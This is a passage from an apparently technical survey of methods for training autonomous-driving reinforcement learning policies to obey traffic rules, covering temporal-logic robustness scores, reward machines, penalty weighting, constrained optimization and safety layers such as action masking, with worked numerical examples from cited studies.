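Because "always" takes a minimum, the score depends only on the worst reading. The drive above (drive A) therefore gets the same score, −4, as two different drives. In drive B, the ego vehicle falls 4 m short at second 2 and stays 4 m short. In drive C, it falls 4 m short for a single reading and otherwise keeps at least as much distance as in A. A policy that progressed from B to A to C would be driving better each time, but its score would not change.

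*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz et al., 2026) describes a similar case. Two trajectories go equally far over the lane line to pass a broken-down car. Only one returns to the lane, but both have the same robustness for staying in the lane.

Researchers have proposed many other scores. The table applies three of them to the invented drives:

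| Drive | Scores at seconds 0–5 | Minimum | Average violation | Smooth minimum | Size and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 5, 1, −4, −1, 3 | −4 | −0.83 | −4.06 | −4 |
| B | 8, 5, −4, −4, −4, −4 | −4 | −2.67 | −5.39 | −7 |
| C | 8, 5, 4, −4, 2, 6 | −4 | −0.67 | −4.00 | −4 |

The average violation counts positive readings as zero and takes the mean. It ranks the three drives sensibly but dilutes brief violations, so a single 4 m shortfall in 600 readings would score −0.007. The measure also does poorly when a formula joins different rules with "and". In an example from Halder and colleagues, one rule is violated by 100 and another is satisfied by 0.1, and an averaging measure returns −50.

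With a smooth minimum, every reading affects the result, which also helps gradient-based optimization. The one in the table is $-\ln(e^{-x_1} + \dots + e^{-x_n})$, where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the readings. It is always lower than the true minimum, so it can penalize lawful driving. For example, if all six readings were 0.5 m on the safe side, it would give −1.29.

Halder and colleagues' own measure combines the size of a violation with its duration. For each reading, it takes the largest sum of violation size and weighted elapsed time over the unbroken run of violations that follows. In the table, each second counts as much as 1 m. Drive B drops to −7 because its violation is still 4 m after three seconds. A and C still tie, and someone has to choose the weight. Halder and colleagues designed the measure for a conventional motion planner, so their experiments don't show how well it would train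 a policy.

### Units, scale and predicates without a margin

Taking the minimum of two rules' scores only makes sense if the scores are comparable. Suppose the ego vehicle is 1 m too close and 0.5 m/s too fast. The combined score is −1, set by the gap, so the agent gets feedback on the gap. If speed is measured in kilometers per hour instead, the excess is 1.8 and the combined score is −1.8, so the agent gets feedback on its speed.

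The usual remedy is to divide each quantity by a constant so that all scores lie between −1 and 1. The constant must be large enough to cover rare extremes, so ordinary values end up close to zero. With a constant of 200 m, for example, a 4 m shortfall scores −0.02. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (Lin, Li and Althoff, 2022) reports this problem in an earlier hand-written score for "in the same lane". Across 1,000 randomly chosen readings from highD, that score's values covered less than a quarter of the available range.

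Squeezing one predicate's scores into a narrow range can distort the score of a whole rule. The safe-distance rule applies only if the other vehicle is in the same lane, so its score can't fall below minus the score for "in the same lane". If that score is 0.05, the agent's penalty is only 0.05 even when its following distance scores −0.4. This is logically correct, since leaving the lane would also end the violation, but it makes dangerous tailgating look trivial.

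"In the same lane" has no obvious margin, because it is formally defined only by whether two vehicles share at least one lane. The hand-written score used distances to lane boundaries and ignored movement, so a car drifting toward the line gets the same score as one driving parallel to it at the same distance.

Lin and colleagues therefore base the score on what could happen next. They sample 1,000 trajectories that the ego vehicle could follow over the next 1.5 seconds, and use recorded or predicted motion for the other vehicles. They then calculate $P$, the share of these futures, averaged over the 1.5 seconds, in which the predicate keeps its present truth value. The score is

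$$\rho = \pm\,\frac{P - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

with a plus sign if the predicate is true now and a minus sign if it is false. $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ are the extremes found in the data. When two vehicles shared a lane, these were about 0.19 and 0.99, so a value of $P = 0.6$ gives a score of 0.51.

Sampling is too slow to repeat at every step, so Lin and colleagues trained a regression model to predict the score from the current scene. If the prediction has the wrong sign, they set it to zero. They then added the score to the cost function of a conventional planner and ran it on 100 highD scenarios. About 88% of the planned trajectories scored higher than the human driver's, against 54% with the hand-written scores, but the two figures are on different scales because each uses its own method's scores. The method also needs a prediction model and training data, and Lin and colleagues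 note that other predicates and datasets may require careful redesign. Unlike the hand-written scores, the new score measures how likely a predicate is to stay true or false, so a car 20 m too close may score no worse than one 10 m too close if neither can restore the gap within 1.5 seconds.

Speed remains a problem in training. The regression model takes about 4 milliseconds per predicate. The safe-distance rule has four predicates, so checking it against five vehicles would take about 80 milliseconds. Over a million training steps, that adds up to about 22 hours on a single processor thread. Huang and colleagues planned to give their network robustness values and predicates as inputs, but found that calculating them repeatedly was too slow. They kept robustness as the reward and used inputs that are faster to compute, such as relative speed, a same-lane flag and the distance to the next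 no-overtaking sign. The network then has to learn how these inputs relate to the rule.

### Rules that depend on the past

A learning agent needs rewards during a drive, but the score for a whole drive is known only at the end. Until then, software can calculate the range in which the final score must lie. At second 2 of drive A, the worst score so far is 1 and a gap can't fall below zero, so the final score for "always keep a safe distance" must be between −26 and 1. At second 3, the upper limit drops to −4, so a violation is certain. For a long drive, this range is usually too wide to be informative. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore prefer short formulas during training. In a highway simulation, they trained with formulas covering at most ten steps and kept longer ones for evaluating the trained policy.

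The range at second 5 still depends on the shortfall at second 3, which can't be determined from the current gap. Standard reinforcement learning assumes the *Markov property*, which means that the current state contains everything relevant to the next reward. For a simple "always" rule, adding the worst score so far to the state restores this property, but other rules require adding more information.

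If two cars cross the line at a stop sign at the same speed and in the same position, but only one stopped first, a reward that depends only on the current state will be the same for both. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used a problem of this kind as its motivating example. A car drives through a residential area and earns a reward of 1 only if it reaches its destination and obeys the right-of-way rules at the intersections along the way.

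One solution is to add past readings to the state. At ten readings per second, a three-second stop fills 30 readings, and the car may then wait much longer for cross traffic. A more compact solution is to add only the stage of the rule that the car has reached.

### A reward machine for the stop line

A *reward machine* is an automaton that tracks these stages and issues the rewards. It has a finite set of stages, a starting stage, a rule for moving between stages when certain events occur, and a reward for each move. The policy receives the current stage along with the ordinary state, so the next reward no longer depends on past events that the policy can't see.

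For the stop-sign rule, which requires standing still for three seconds within a meter of the line, the machine could look like this:

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | Car stands still within 1 m of the line | Waiting, clock starts at 0 | 0 |
| Approaching | Car crosses the line | Approaching the next stop line | −10 |
| Waiting | Car moves before 3 s are up | Approaching | 0 |
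| Waiting | Clock reaches 3 s | Cleared | 0 |
| Cleared | Car crosses the line | Approaching the next stop line | +1 |

If none of the listed events occurs, the stage stays the same and the reward is 0.

Suppose a car is 8.6 m from the line, travelling at 4 m/s, and brakes at a constant rate. It stops after four seconds, 0.6 m short of the line, and the machine moves from "approaching" to "waiting". At second 7, the clock reaches three seconds and the machine moves to "cleared". The car crosses the line at second 8 and earns 1 point.

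A second car brakes in the same way but moves off at second 6, after only two seconds at rest. The machine returns to "approaching", and the car loses 10 points when it crosses the line. If a car rolls through at walking pace, the machine stays in "approaching" and the car loses the same 10 points.

The machine resets after each crossing, so one proper stop doesn't count for every later stop sign, whereas it could in the temporal-logic formula. Without the reward for crossing, or some other reward for progress, a policy could avoid the penalty by never crossing.

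An ordinary reward machine has no clock, so it would need a chain of 30 stages to count three seconds at ten steps per second. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks to reward machines. The policy must then receive the clock reading as well as the stage.

The project page *Traffic Rule Compliant AVs using end-to-end RL* describes a reward machine that combines the stop-line rule with a safe following distance. It reports that the trained policies obeyed the rules and avoided collisions in every scenario tested in a simple highway simulator. The page doesn't include the details of the reward machine, which are to appear in a forthcoming manuscript.

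Some reward machines for driving have no memory. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses one with four stages: keeping the lane or changing it, each with or without safe distances. The policy earns a reward for speed only in the two safe stages. The stage depends on the current positions, speeds and target lane, but not on the previous stage, so an ordinary reward function could give the same rewards. This design suits the simple form of the safe-distance rule but could not enforce a stop sign.

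### Reward machines for signal temporal logic

Two projects from 2026 connect reward machines with STL. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues design the machine by hand and use short STL formulas as its events. In their highway simulation, the events include another car being too close for ten steps in a row and the ego vehicle staying out of the right lane for ten steps. The policy's driving, as measured by their formulas, improved with training under every setting they tried, and changing the penalty for staying out of the right lane had the expected effect. They didn't compare their method with an ordinary reward on the highway.

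Gómez Ruiz and colleagues compared training with and without the reward machine in a grid world where the agent had to pick up a key and then open a door. On the largest grid, the average reward was 0.98 with the reward machine and 0.20 without it. In another test, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart while moving to one target and then to another. Some policies stayed at the first target, where they kept collecting a modest reward. When the researchers added an STL formula that detects this and ends the episode, all ten training runs learned the full task.

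Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, derive the machine from the formula instead. Suppose a rule requires that a short gap be safe again within three seconds. When the gap falls short, the automaton splits into two copies. One continues to watch for new shortfalls and the other starts a clock, and both must succeed. In drive A, clocks would start at seconds 3 and 4, and both timed copies would succeed at second 5. The copies share a fixed total weight. The reward at each step is proportional to the weight of the copies whose requirements are currently met, so an open deadline lowers the reward until the vehicle meets it. Bozkurt and colleagues show that a policy earning the maximum possible return satisfies the formula with probability 1.

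They tested the method on a cart with a pole and four simulated robot arms or hands, not on driving. The agent had to visit two regions in order and stay within safe limits. In a harder version, it also had to return to the center within 30 steps of each visit. The alternatives used robustness as the reward and either added up to 500 past observations to the state or used a network with memory. Without the deadline, some performed about as well as the reward machines in one of the five environments. With the deadline, the alternatives' performance fell substantially, while the reward machines produced policies that satisfied the formula almost every time.

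The alternatives differed from the reward machines in both memory and reward, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. A simplified version of the method, which treated each predicate as either true or false, is more informative. Its policies satisfied the formulas about as often as those of the full version, though usually with smaller margins. A true-or-false signal can evidently be enough if the agent also knows which stage it has reached and gets rewards along the way.

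The main limitation is memory, because every open deadline may need its own entry in a list. Bozkurt and colleagues limited the list to 50 entries, and when it is full, the method treats any new deadline as a violation. In traffic, each vehicle that cuts in would start its own three-second deadline, and another would start at every step while the gap stays short. At ten steps per second, a single vehicle could occupy 30 entries.

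## Training with rule terms in the reward

The most direct way to train a policy on a formalized rule is to subtract points whenever the ego vehicle breaks it. The reward at time step $t$ is then

$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t - \sum_i w_i\, v_{i,t}$$

The policy receives the task reward for the driving itself, for example for speed or progress along the route. The violation $v_{i,t}$ is 1 if the ego vehicle is breaking rule $i$ at that step and 0 otherwise. It can also be the size of the violation, measured by robustness. The designer chooses each weight $w_i$.

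### What a weight means

The weight of a rule term sets the size of the penalty, and a well-trained policy breaks the rule whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty takes away. Because of discounting, a penalty counts for less the later it comes. Suppose the ego vehicle can gain 5 points at once by pulling out to overtake a truck, but will still be in the left lane when it passes a no-overtaking sign 100 steps later, which brings a penalty of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty counts for 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 points at the moment of the decision, so overtaking yields a net gain of 1.3 points. The penalty would have to exceed about 13.7 to prevent it.

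How much the penalty counts also depends on the length of a time step. At ten steps per second, the sign in this example is 10 seconds away. At twenty steps per second, it would be 200 steps away and the penalty would count for only 1.3 points. Uncertainty also lowers the expected penalty. In the original example, it is 1.8 points if the ego vehicle has an even chance of getting back into the right lane in time.

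Equal weights don't make two rules equally important when the penalty applies at every step of a violation. A car that runs a stop sign is penalized only for the step in which it crosses the line. At 10 steps per second, a car that breaks the keep-right rule by staying in the left lane for 20 seconds is penalized for 200 steps, so it loses 200 times as much reward.

If every penalty is very large, the agent may learn to stay parked before it learns to drive, because an untrained policy breaks rules constantly. For example, if a typical early attempt at a route earns 20 task points and incurs three penalties of 10, it scores −10, while a car that stays parked scores 0.

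### Common faults in driving rewards

Designers have often set penalties far too low. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely, usually by corresponding with their authors. It compared how each reward function scores a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that could be compared this way, seven gave the crashing car the higher score.

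This can easily happen. Suppose a full trip earns 100 points for progress and a crash costs 40. A car that crashes halfway has earned 50 points and lost 40, which leaves it 10 points ahead of the parked car. (Knox and colleagues left out discounting in these comparisons, and so does this example.)

The remaining two reward functions failed a stricter test, which asks how often a car could crash before driving scores no better than staying parked. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed and $G$ is the total score of a trip, the break-even point is where

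$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

With a crash penalty of 150 in the example, a crash halfway scores −100 and the break-even point is $p$ = 0.5. For trips of 10 km, that is one crash every 15 km. Moving the break-even point to one crash per million kilometers would require a penalty of 10 million points. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that, under the most cautious of the nine reward functions, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds and still break even.

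The same comparison works for traffic rules. A designer can compare the reward for a trip that runs one red light and arrives a minute early with the reward for one that waits for green. If the first trip scores higher, the weight on the red-light rule is too small.

Another common fault is to reward behavior that usually goes with good driving instead of the outcomes that matter. At least 13 of the 19 publications did this, for instance by rewarding a car for staying near the center of its lane or penalizing lane changes. A penalty on lane changes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues think a driving reward should measure whether the car obeys the law, so the fault lies in penalties for breaking rules that the designer made up because they tend to produce safer driving, not in penalties for real traffic violations.

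Rewards can also leave out something important, count the same harm twice, or contain loopholes. In the classic loophole, an agent drives in circles to collect rewards for progress and never reaches its destination.

Designers rarely derive their weights from principles. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily. Weights found this way suit the algorithm and scenarios used for tuning, and may not work elsewhere. Knox and colleagues examined ten publications closely, and only one fully stated its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. Without these details, a reader cannot repeat a calculation like the one for the no-overtaking sign.

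To keep the car from learning to stay parked, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves. A designer could do the same with a traffic rule's weight.

### Two early experiments with fixed weights

In *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*, Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020) used the basic design almost unchanged. Forty simulated cars shared one policy on a small road network. At each step, a car earned its speed divided by the top speed, so at most 1 point, and lost 1 point for each rule it was breaking. The three rules required it to slow down at intersections, keep its distance and use the right lane when that lane was free. Each was a simple test of the current situation, without temporal logic.

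Cars trained with the penalties collided less often but drove more slowly than cars trained without them. When Talamini and colleagues put more cars on the network, congestion kept the total distance driven under the rules from growing further. Without the rules, the number of collisions kept rising. They see an advantage in penalties over outright prohibitions, since a car can still break a rule if that is the only way to avoid a crash. They did not report how often the cars broke the rules, so the experiment shows that the penalties made traffic safer but not that they made the cars comply.

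An error in the distance rule may account for much of the slowdown. The braking distance formula in the submitted manuscript multiplies the squared speed by twice the deceleration instead of dividing by it. The cars could see only 50 units ahead, and the rule treated a clear road as a gap of that length. If the simulation used the formula as printed, any car faster than about 3.3 broke the rule even on an empty road. A car at the top speed of 50 would then have earned 1 − 1 = 0 points per step, less than a car driving at 3.3. Even the correct formula would have penalized any speed above about 13.

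Li, Patel and Büskens (2024) used two temporal logic rules in the reward in *Let Hybrid A\* Path Planner Obey Traffic Rules*. Their agent chose between keeping its lane, moving left and moving right, and a conventional planner turned each choice into a path. One rule required the car to stay in the rightmost lane unless traffic was dense. The other allowed a lane change only with a safe distance to the vehicle ahead. Each violation reduced the reward by 1 point per step.

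The reward had no other terms, so a car could get the best possible score, 0, by following a slow vehicle forever. In one test of a simpler variant, the agent did little besides follow a slow vehicle. The lane-change rule also did not account for the vehicle behind, so the reward did not penalize cutting in front of it.

The main technical problem was that a lane change took about 300 simulation steps, so an agent that issued a new command at every step kept requesting maneuvers that the planner had to reject. Li and colleagues therefore had the agent issue a command only once every 300 steps and gave it the discounted sum of the rewards over those steps. This made training more stable. With their discount factor of 0.99, though, a violation in the last of the 300 steps counts for only a twentieth as much as one in the first. They found that averaging the rewards instead made the results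 even more stable.

On a second simulated map, the agent obeyed the keep-right rule in more than 85% of time steps in every run. An agent that decided at every step obeyed it in 78% of time steps in its worst run. Li and colleagues also tested the method on two physical model cars and showed that it ran in real time, but they gave no compliance figures for those cars.

### Adjusting the weight during training

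Instead of setting the price of a violation, a designer can set the amount of violation to tolerate and let the training process find the price. The agent then maximizes its expected task return $J_R$ while keeping its expected violation cost $J_C$ below a limit $d$. The weight, usually written λ in this setting, changes after each update of the policy:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

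Here α determines how fast the weight changes. Suppose the cost limit is 0.1 and α is 0.5. If the policy's cost is 0.3, the weight rises by 0.1. If the cost later drops to 0.06, the weight falls by 0.02, which gives the task reward more influence on the policy.

This removes much of the trial and error, but the limit applies to an average, so a policy can stay within it while committing a serious violation on a few drives. If several rules share one limit, the designer must still decide how much each counts toward the total. If the policy can't get below the limit, the weight keeps rising until it reaches the maximum the designer has set.

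Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) combined this method with linear temporal logic in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. (PPO, proximal policy optimization, is a popular algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update.) The setup resembles a reward machine in that each formula has an automaton, which issues a cost when the car violates the formula. The rules, none of which came from a traffic code, covered collisions, leaving the lane or road, speeding and erratic steering.

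In the CARLA simulator, the collision rate was 0.143 with a strict cost limit, compared with 0.262 for ordinary PPO. Each figure is the average of three training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the difference may be due to chance. The policy with the strict limit completed only about 8% of its routes, and ordinary PPO only about 1%. A looser limit raised route completion to 24%, with a collision rate of 0.170.

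The strict limit was 0.02, but Zhang and colleagues list an average cost of 0.25 for that policy, so the policy may never have met the limit during training. It is also unclear how much the temporal formulas contributed. One variant that penalized only collisions completed 27% of its routes with a collision rate of 0.193, although its route completion varied widely between runs.

Even a well-tuned weight on a rule term can only enforce the formula as written. For example, Zhang and colleagues illustrate temporal logic with a rule that entering an intersection must eventually be followed by a green light. A car that runs a red light still satisfies this rule if the light later turns green.

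### A critic that looks beyond the planner's horizon

The no-overtaking sign is a problem for conventional motion planners. At 25 m/s, a planner with a 2-second horizon plans 50 m ahead. If the ego vehicle is beside a long truck when the sign comes within that range, it may have no room to return to the right lane before the sign, even though it hasn't yet broken any rule.

Huang and colleagues addressed this by training a critic to estimate what happens after the horizon. They used three German interstate rules:

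- Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, with time to restore it after a cut-in.
- Don't drive faster than the traffic to the left, unless that traffic is congested, queuing or moving slowly.
- Be in the rightmost lane when passing a no-overtaking sign.

The first two rules come from the work of Maierhofer and colleagues, but the second leaves out some exceptions because the data lacked the necessary road features. The third rule is new and stricter than a ban on overtaking, since a car alone in the left lane would break it.

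A conventional planner replaces the actor network. Every half second, it generates a set of 2-second trajectories, discards those that are physically impossible or lead to a collision, and picks the one with the lowest cost. The planner subtracts the critic's values when computing this cost, which lowers the cost of trajectories through high-value states. The critic learns from the resulting drives. Its value for a state includes later rewards, so it can assign a low value to a position beside a truck well before the sign is within the planner's horizon.

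The discount factor was 0.99 and each step lasted 0.1 seconds. At 25 m/s, a sign 100 m ahead is 4 seconds, or 40 steps, away, so a violation there keeps about 67% of its weight, which is enough to influence the choice of trajectory.

The reward was 10 times a term for the rule's robustness plus 8 times a term for progress. Huang and colleagues added the progress term after noticing that, when only robustness is rewarded, the value of a compliant car's state falls as the car approaches its destination. The car earns reward at every step, and fewer steps remain, so a planner guided by these values would have an incentive not to arrive. At 0.5 points per step, for example, the value would be about 32 with 100 steps to go and about 5 with 10 steps to go.

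The paper trains a separate critic for each of three rules, which avoids weighing the rules against one another during training. Anyone who uses the critics together must still choose weights for them. The paper ranks the rules by priority but reports no test that combines the critics.

The training data came from 100 highD scenarios. Since highD contains no signs prohibiting overtaking, Huang and colleagues inserted one by hand in each scenario, at a random point between 100 and 350 m along the road. Their baseline was a planner that used no learning and scored each position by its immediate robustness.

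The main evidence is a set of maps that color each position on the road by its score. With a sign at 300 m, the critic's values began to fall at about 230 m, and the comparison planner's scores dropped at 250 m. The critic received the distance to the sign from 100 m away, but the comparison planner detected the sign only from 50 m, so it could not have reacted before 250 m. The 20 m difference may therefore reflect only the critic's longer range.

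The shape of the map is better evidence that the critic learned to look ahead. The critic's values fell earlier in the left lane than in the right, which makes sense because a car on the left needs time to move over. A longer detection range alone would make the comparison planner's drop come earlier, but would not make it depend on the lane.

The results for the other rules are mixed. For the safe-distance rule, the critic gave low values to a wider area behind other vehicles, including positions in neighboring lanes. Huang and colleagues interpret this as accounting for possible lane changes. The critic became good at predicting returns, but the average reward per drive fell from about 300 to 150 early in training and stayed there, which they suggest may be due to overfitting. For the rule on traffic to the left, the critic's predictions fluctuated, and Huang and colleagues call for more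 data and longer training.

The paper shows that a critic can learn to give plausible warnings of future violations. It reports no violation rates for either planner, so it does not show whether the warnings reduced violations.

### Fine-tuning a vision-language-action model on the Highway Code

Dagda and colleagues applied rule rewards to a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image, the vehicle's state and a navigation instruction, and produces throttle and steering commands along with a written explanation. They first trained a two-billion-parameter model to imitate a simulated demonstrator, then fine-tuned it using reinforcement learning with rewards based on three checks drawn from the UK Highway Code.

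The checks use first-order logic, which describes objects and their properties but has no operators for time. A second vision-language model, which stays fixed, labels the scene, for example as having a wet road or a pedestrian waiting to cross. A reasoning engine uses the labels to determine which checks apply and how strict they are. The desired speed is the lowest of the limits for road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility. The required following distance is a base stopping distance multiplied by the largest of several factors for the conditions. The check on road-user priority requires the car to start slowing when it must give way.

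For each image, the system samples four candidate actions close to the model's own prediction and projects where each would take the car a moment later. If $n$ rules apply, the reward for a candidate action $a$ is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} s_r + 0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n} - \lVert a - a^{*} \rVert^2$$

where $s_r$ is +1 if the action satisfies rule $r$ and −1 if it violates it, $n_{\text{pass}}$ is the number of rules satisfied, and $a^{*}$ is the demonstrator's action. Training makes the candidates that score above the group's average more likely.

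Keeping a rule instead of breaking it raises the reward by 2.05 points if it is the only rule that applies, but by 0.68 if all three rules apply. A throttle setting that differs from the demonstrator's by half the full range lowers the reward by 0.25 points. The rules therefore usually outweigh imitation, though each counts for less in complicated scenes. Discounting plays no part, because the reward excludes anything that happens after the short projection.

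The overall pass rate on held-out images rose from 92.9% to 97.6% with the best of three training algorithms. The improvement varied greatly by rule. The table converts the reported scores into the share of frames in which the model passed, counting only frames where the rule applied:

| Check | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable speed | 96.0% | 100% |
| Following distance | 87.3% | 89.9% |
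| Priority of road users | 0% | 100% |

Dagda and colleagues attribute the weak result for following distance to the difficulty of reasoning about other vehicles over long periods. A simpler explanation is that each check in the reward only returns pass or fail. Braking at 4 m/s² for half a second changes the car's position by only 0.5 m, so if the gap is 5 m too short, all four candidates fail and braking gets no advantage. The priority check only tests whether the car begins to slow down, so it can distinguish between candidates immediately.

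The source of the improvement in giving way is less clear than the table suggests. Dagda and colleagues retrained the model with one rule at a time left out of the reward. Without the priority rule, violations of that rule rose from 0% to 6.1%, which they take as evidence that the model learns each behavior from the corresponding rule. But priority violations rose almost as much without the speed rule, to 5.4%, and also rose without the distance rule, to 4.4%.

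Some of the improvement may also have come from further imitation. During fine-tuning, the average throttle error relative to the demonstrator fell from 47% to 19%. A model fine-tuned with the imitation term alone would show how much the rules added, but the paper doesn't include one.

The most compliant model was also the most cautious. When going straight, it braked in 38.7% of cases and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 30% and about 10% for the models trained with the other two algorithms. The reward has no term for reaching a destination, so extra braking lowers it only if the braking departs from what the demonstrator did.

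The test can't show whether such a model would drive prudently or hold up traffic, because the model never drove. It predicted five time steps of actions for each of about 3,600 recorded CARLA images, and its predictions didn't affect later images. The training reward and the test results both came from the same scene labels and rule checks, so a mistake in them would go unnoticed. Dagda and colleagues plan to let the model drive in the simulator.

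### Choosing the training situations

A policy learns nothing from a penalty in situations where the rule never applies, so the choice of training situations matters as much as the weights. One option is a *curriculum*, which usually moves from easy situations to harder ones. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 driving system by Peiss and colleagues with traffic rules built into its curriculum. Another option is to search for situations where the current policy breaks a rule and train on those. Engineers call this search *falsification* because it looks for a counterexample to the claim that a system meets its specification.

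Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) tried this with ships in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*. Like traffic rules, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea often require one party to give way to another. The study covered crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters between two vessels. Once an encounter has lasted a minute, the ego vessel must change course by at least 20° within the next 75 seconds and be off its collision course within 150 seconds.

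A verdict on this rule therefore takes 210 seconds, or 14 time steps. Müller and colleagues checked the rule repeatedly during each voyage instead of once at the end, so the penalty came soon after the mistake. With their discount factor of 0.99, a penalty delayed by 14 steps kept about 87% of its value.

Before each round of training, the system created 16 new scenarios. It placed the ego vessel and another vessel at random, then tried up to 320 ways of steering the other vessel. The search first looked for movements that came closer to causing an encounter, and once one occurred, for movements that made the ego vessel respond as badly as possible. The other vessel also had to obey the rules, so that any violation was the ego vessel's fault. The policy trained on the 1,024 most recent scenarios, which kept the search focused on the policy's current weaknesses.

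The comparison agent used the same reward function and learning algorithm but trained on random encounters. Müller and colleagues trained each kind of agent ten times and tested all of them in 10,000 random scenarios and 10,000 found by the search. They tried three search methods, which gave similar results:

| Measure | Trained on random scenarios | Trained on searched scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance where a rule applied, random tests | 78.3% | 89–90% |
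| Compliance where a rule applied, searched tests | 35.9% | 72–73% |
| Reached the goal, random tests | 75.1% | 44–47% |

The random tests give the fairer comparison, because the searched tests came from the same pools of scenarios that the search-trained agents had used in training. Even in the random tests, the share of rule violations fell by about half, but the agents also made wider evasive turns and reached their goals much less often. Müller and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between obeying the rules and reaching the goal.

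All agents had the same reward function, so the training situations alone caused this shift. An agent that rarely encounters situations in which it would break a rule is rarely penalized, so breaking the rule lowers its average reward only slightly. Filling the training set with such situations has much the same effect as increasing the penalty's weight, and it can likewise make a policy overcautious.

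The method would be harder to apply to road traffic. Müller and colleagues limited encounters to two vessels because a third can easily force the ego vessel to break at least one rule, and a busy road has many more participants. All the tests were in simulation, and even the best agents broke the rules in about a tenth of the random encounters where a rule applied. To guarantee compliance, Müller and colleagues propose combining the learned policy with a safeguard that intervenes when the policy chooses an action that would break a rule.

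## Blocking actions that would break a rule

A safety layer blocks or replaces any action that fails a formal check, whereas a reward penalty only discourages violations. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) distinguishes three levels of assurance. Soft constraints, such as rule terms in the reward, make violations rarer on average. Probabilistic guarantees limit the chance of a violation. Hard guarantees rule out violations if their assumptions hold.

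Krasowski considers it impractical to verify a trained driving policy before deployment, because the designer would have to check it in every traffic situation that could occur and repeat the check after every update. A safety layer only has to check the actions available in the current situation. It also works during training, when the policy performs worst.

### Masking, replacement and projection

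Suppose the policy wants to accelerate at 2 m/s², but the formal check allows at most 0.5 m/s². A safety layer can deal with this in three ways:

- *Action masking* removes unverified actions before the policy chooses. If the options are −4, −2, 0 and 2 m/s², the policy can choose only among the first three.
- *Action replacement* lets the policy choose, then substitutes a verified action if the choice fails. The substitute might be a prepared emergency maneuver, such as braking at 4 m/s².
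- *Action projection* also acts after the choice, but picks the verified action closest to it, here 0.5 m/s².

Masking suits a short list of discrete actions, because the layer can check them all. The layer can't check every option for continuous steering and acceleration, because there are infinitely many. Replacement needs only one check and one fallback, so it works with either kind of action. Projection changes the policy's action the least, but the layer needs a mathematical description of all the verified actions and has to find the one closest to the policy's choice at every step.

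Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* opens with a survey of road research in which all the masking systems use discrete actions and all the projection systems use continuous ones. Wang and Althoff point out that a discrete action like "change lane" usually needs a separate planner to turn it into a path, and that a coarse list of options may exclude the best driving.

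Replacement and projection complicate training. If the policy selects acceleration and the layer brakes instead, the next reward results from braking, so the designer has to decide which action to assign it to. Any of the three layers can also be too strict. For example, a crude check may allow a car only to stand still at a busy urban junction.

### Limiting the risk at an intersection

An early example of masking with temporal logic comes from Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*. Their simulated ego vehicle had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights while another car and a pedestrian moved through it. The requirement was

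$$\neg\text{collision}\; U\; \text{goal}$$

or, in words, no collision until the ego vehicle has completed the turn. The mask was meant to ensure this with a probability of at least 0.9999.

The ego vehicle could brake hard, brake moderately, keep its speed or accelerate. For each action $a$ in each state $s$, Bouton and colleagues calculated the highest achievable probability $P$ of satisfying the formula, assuming the safest possible driving afterwards:

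$$P(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} P(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is a possible next state. The calculation starts with a probability of 1 for states in which the turn is complete and 0 for all others, and repeats until the values settle. The mask then permits only actions with $P$ above 0.9999. If no action meets this threshold, the vehicle takes the safest one available.

This calculation is done before training, over a grid of positions and speeds. The ego vehicle has 204 grid states, the other car 793 and the pedestrian 145, which makes more than 23 million combinations. Bouton and colleagues therefore solved the problem separately for the car and the pedestrian, and allowed only actions that were acceptable in both cases.

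In 10,000 simulated turns, the masked policy never collided and took 28 time steps on average. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent with a collision penalty took 22 steps but collided in 0.96% of turns. An agent that picked permitted actions at random also never collided but took 87 steps, so the mask alone was enough to prevent collisions, and learning made the turns faster. Raising the collision penalty could not replace the mask, because the unmasked agent stopped moving altogether when a collision lost it 5 points and completing the turn earned it 1.

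The guarantee is weaker than the threshold suggests. Each check assumes the safest possible driving afterwards, but the agent may take another slightly risky action at the next step. If each of 28 decisions carried a risk of 0.0001, the total would be nearly 0.3%. Solving the problem separately for each road user also weakens the guarantee, because waiting for the pedestrian might leave the ego vehicle in the path of the car. The test was too small to confirm that the threshold was met, because even with no collisions in 10,000 turns, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000.

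The formula covers only collisions. A right-of-way rule in temporal logic could replace it, but the method would still need the probability of each movement of the other road users.

### Checking every possible movement

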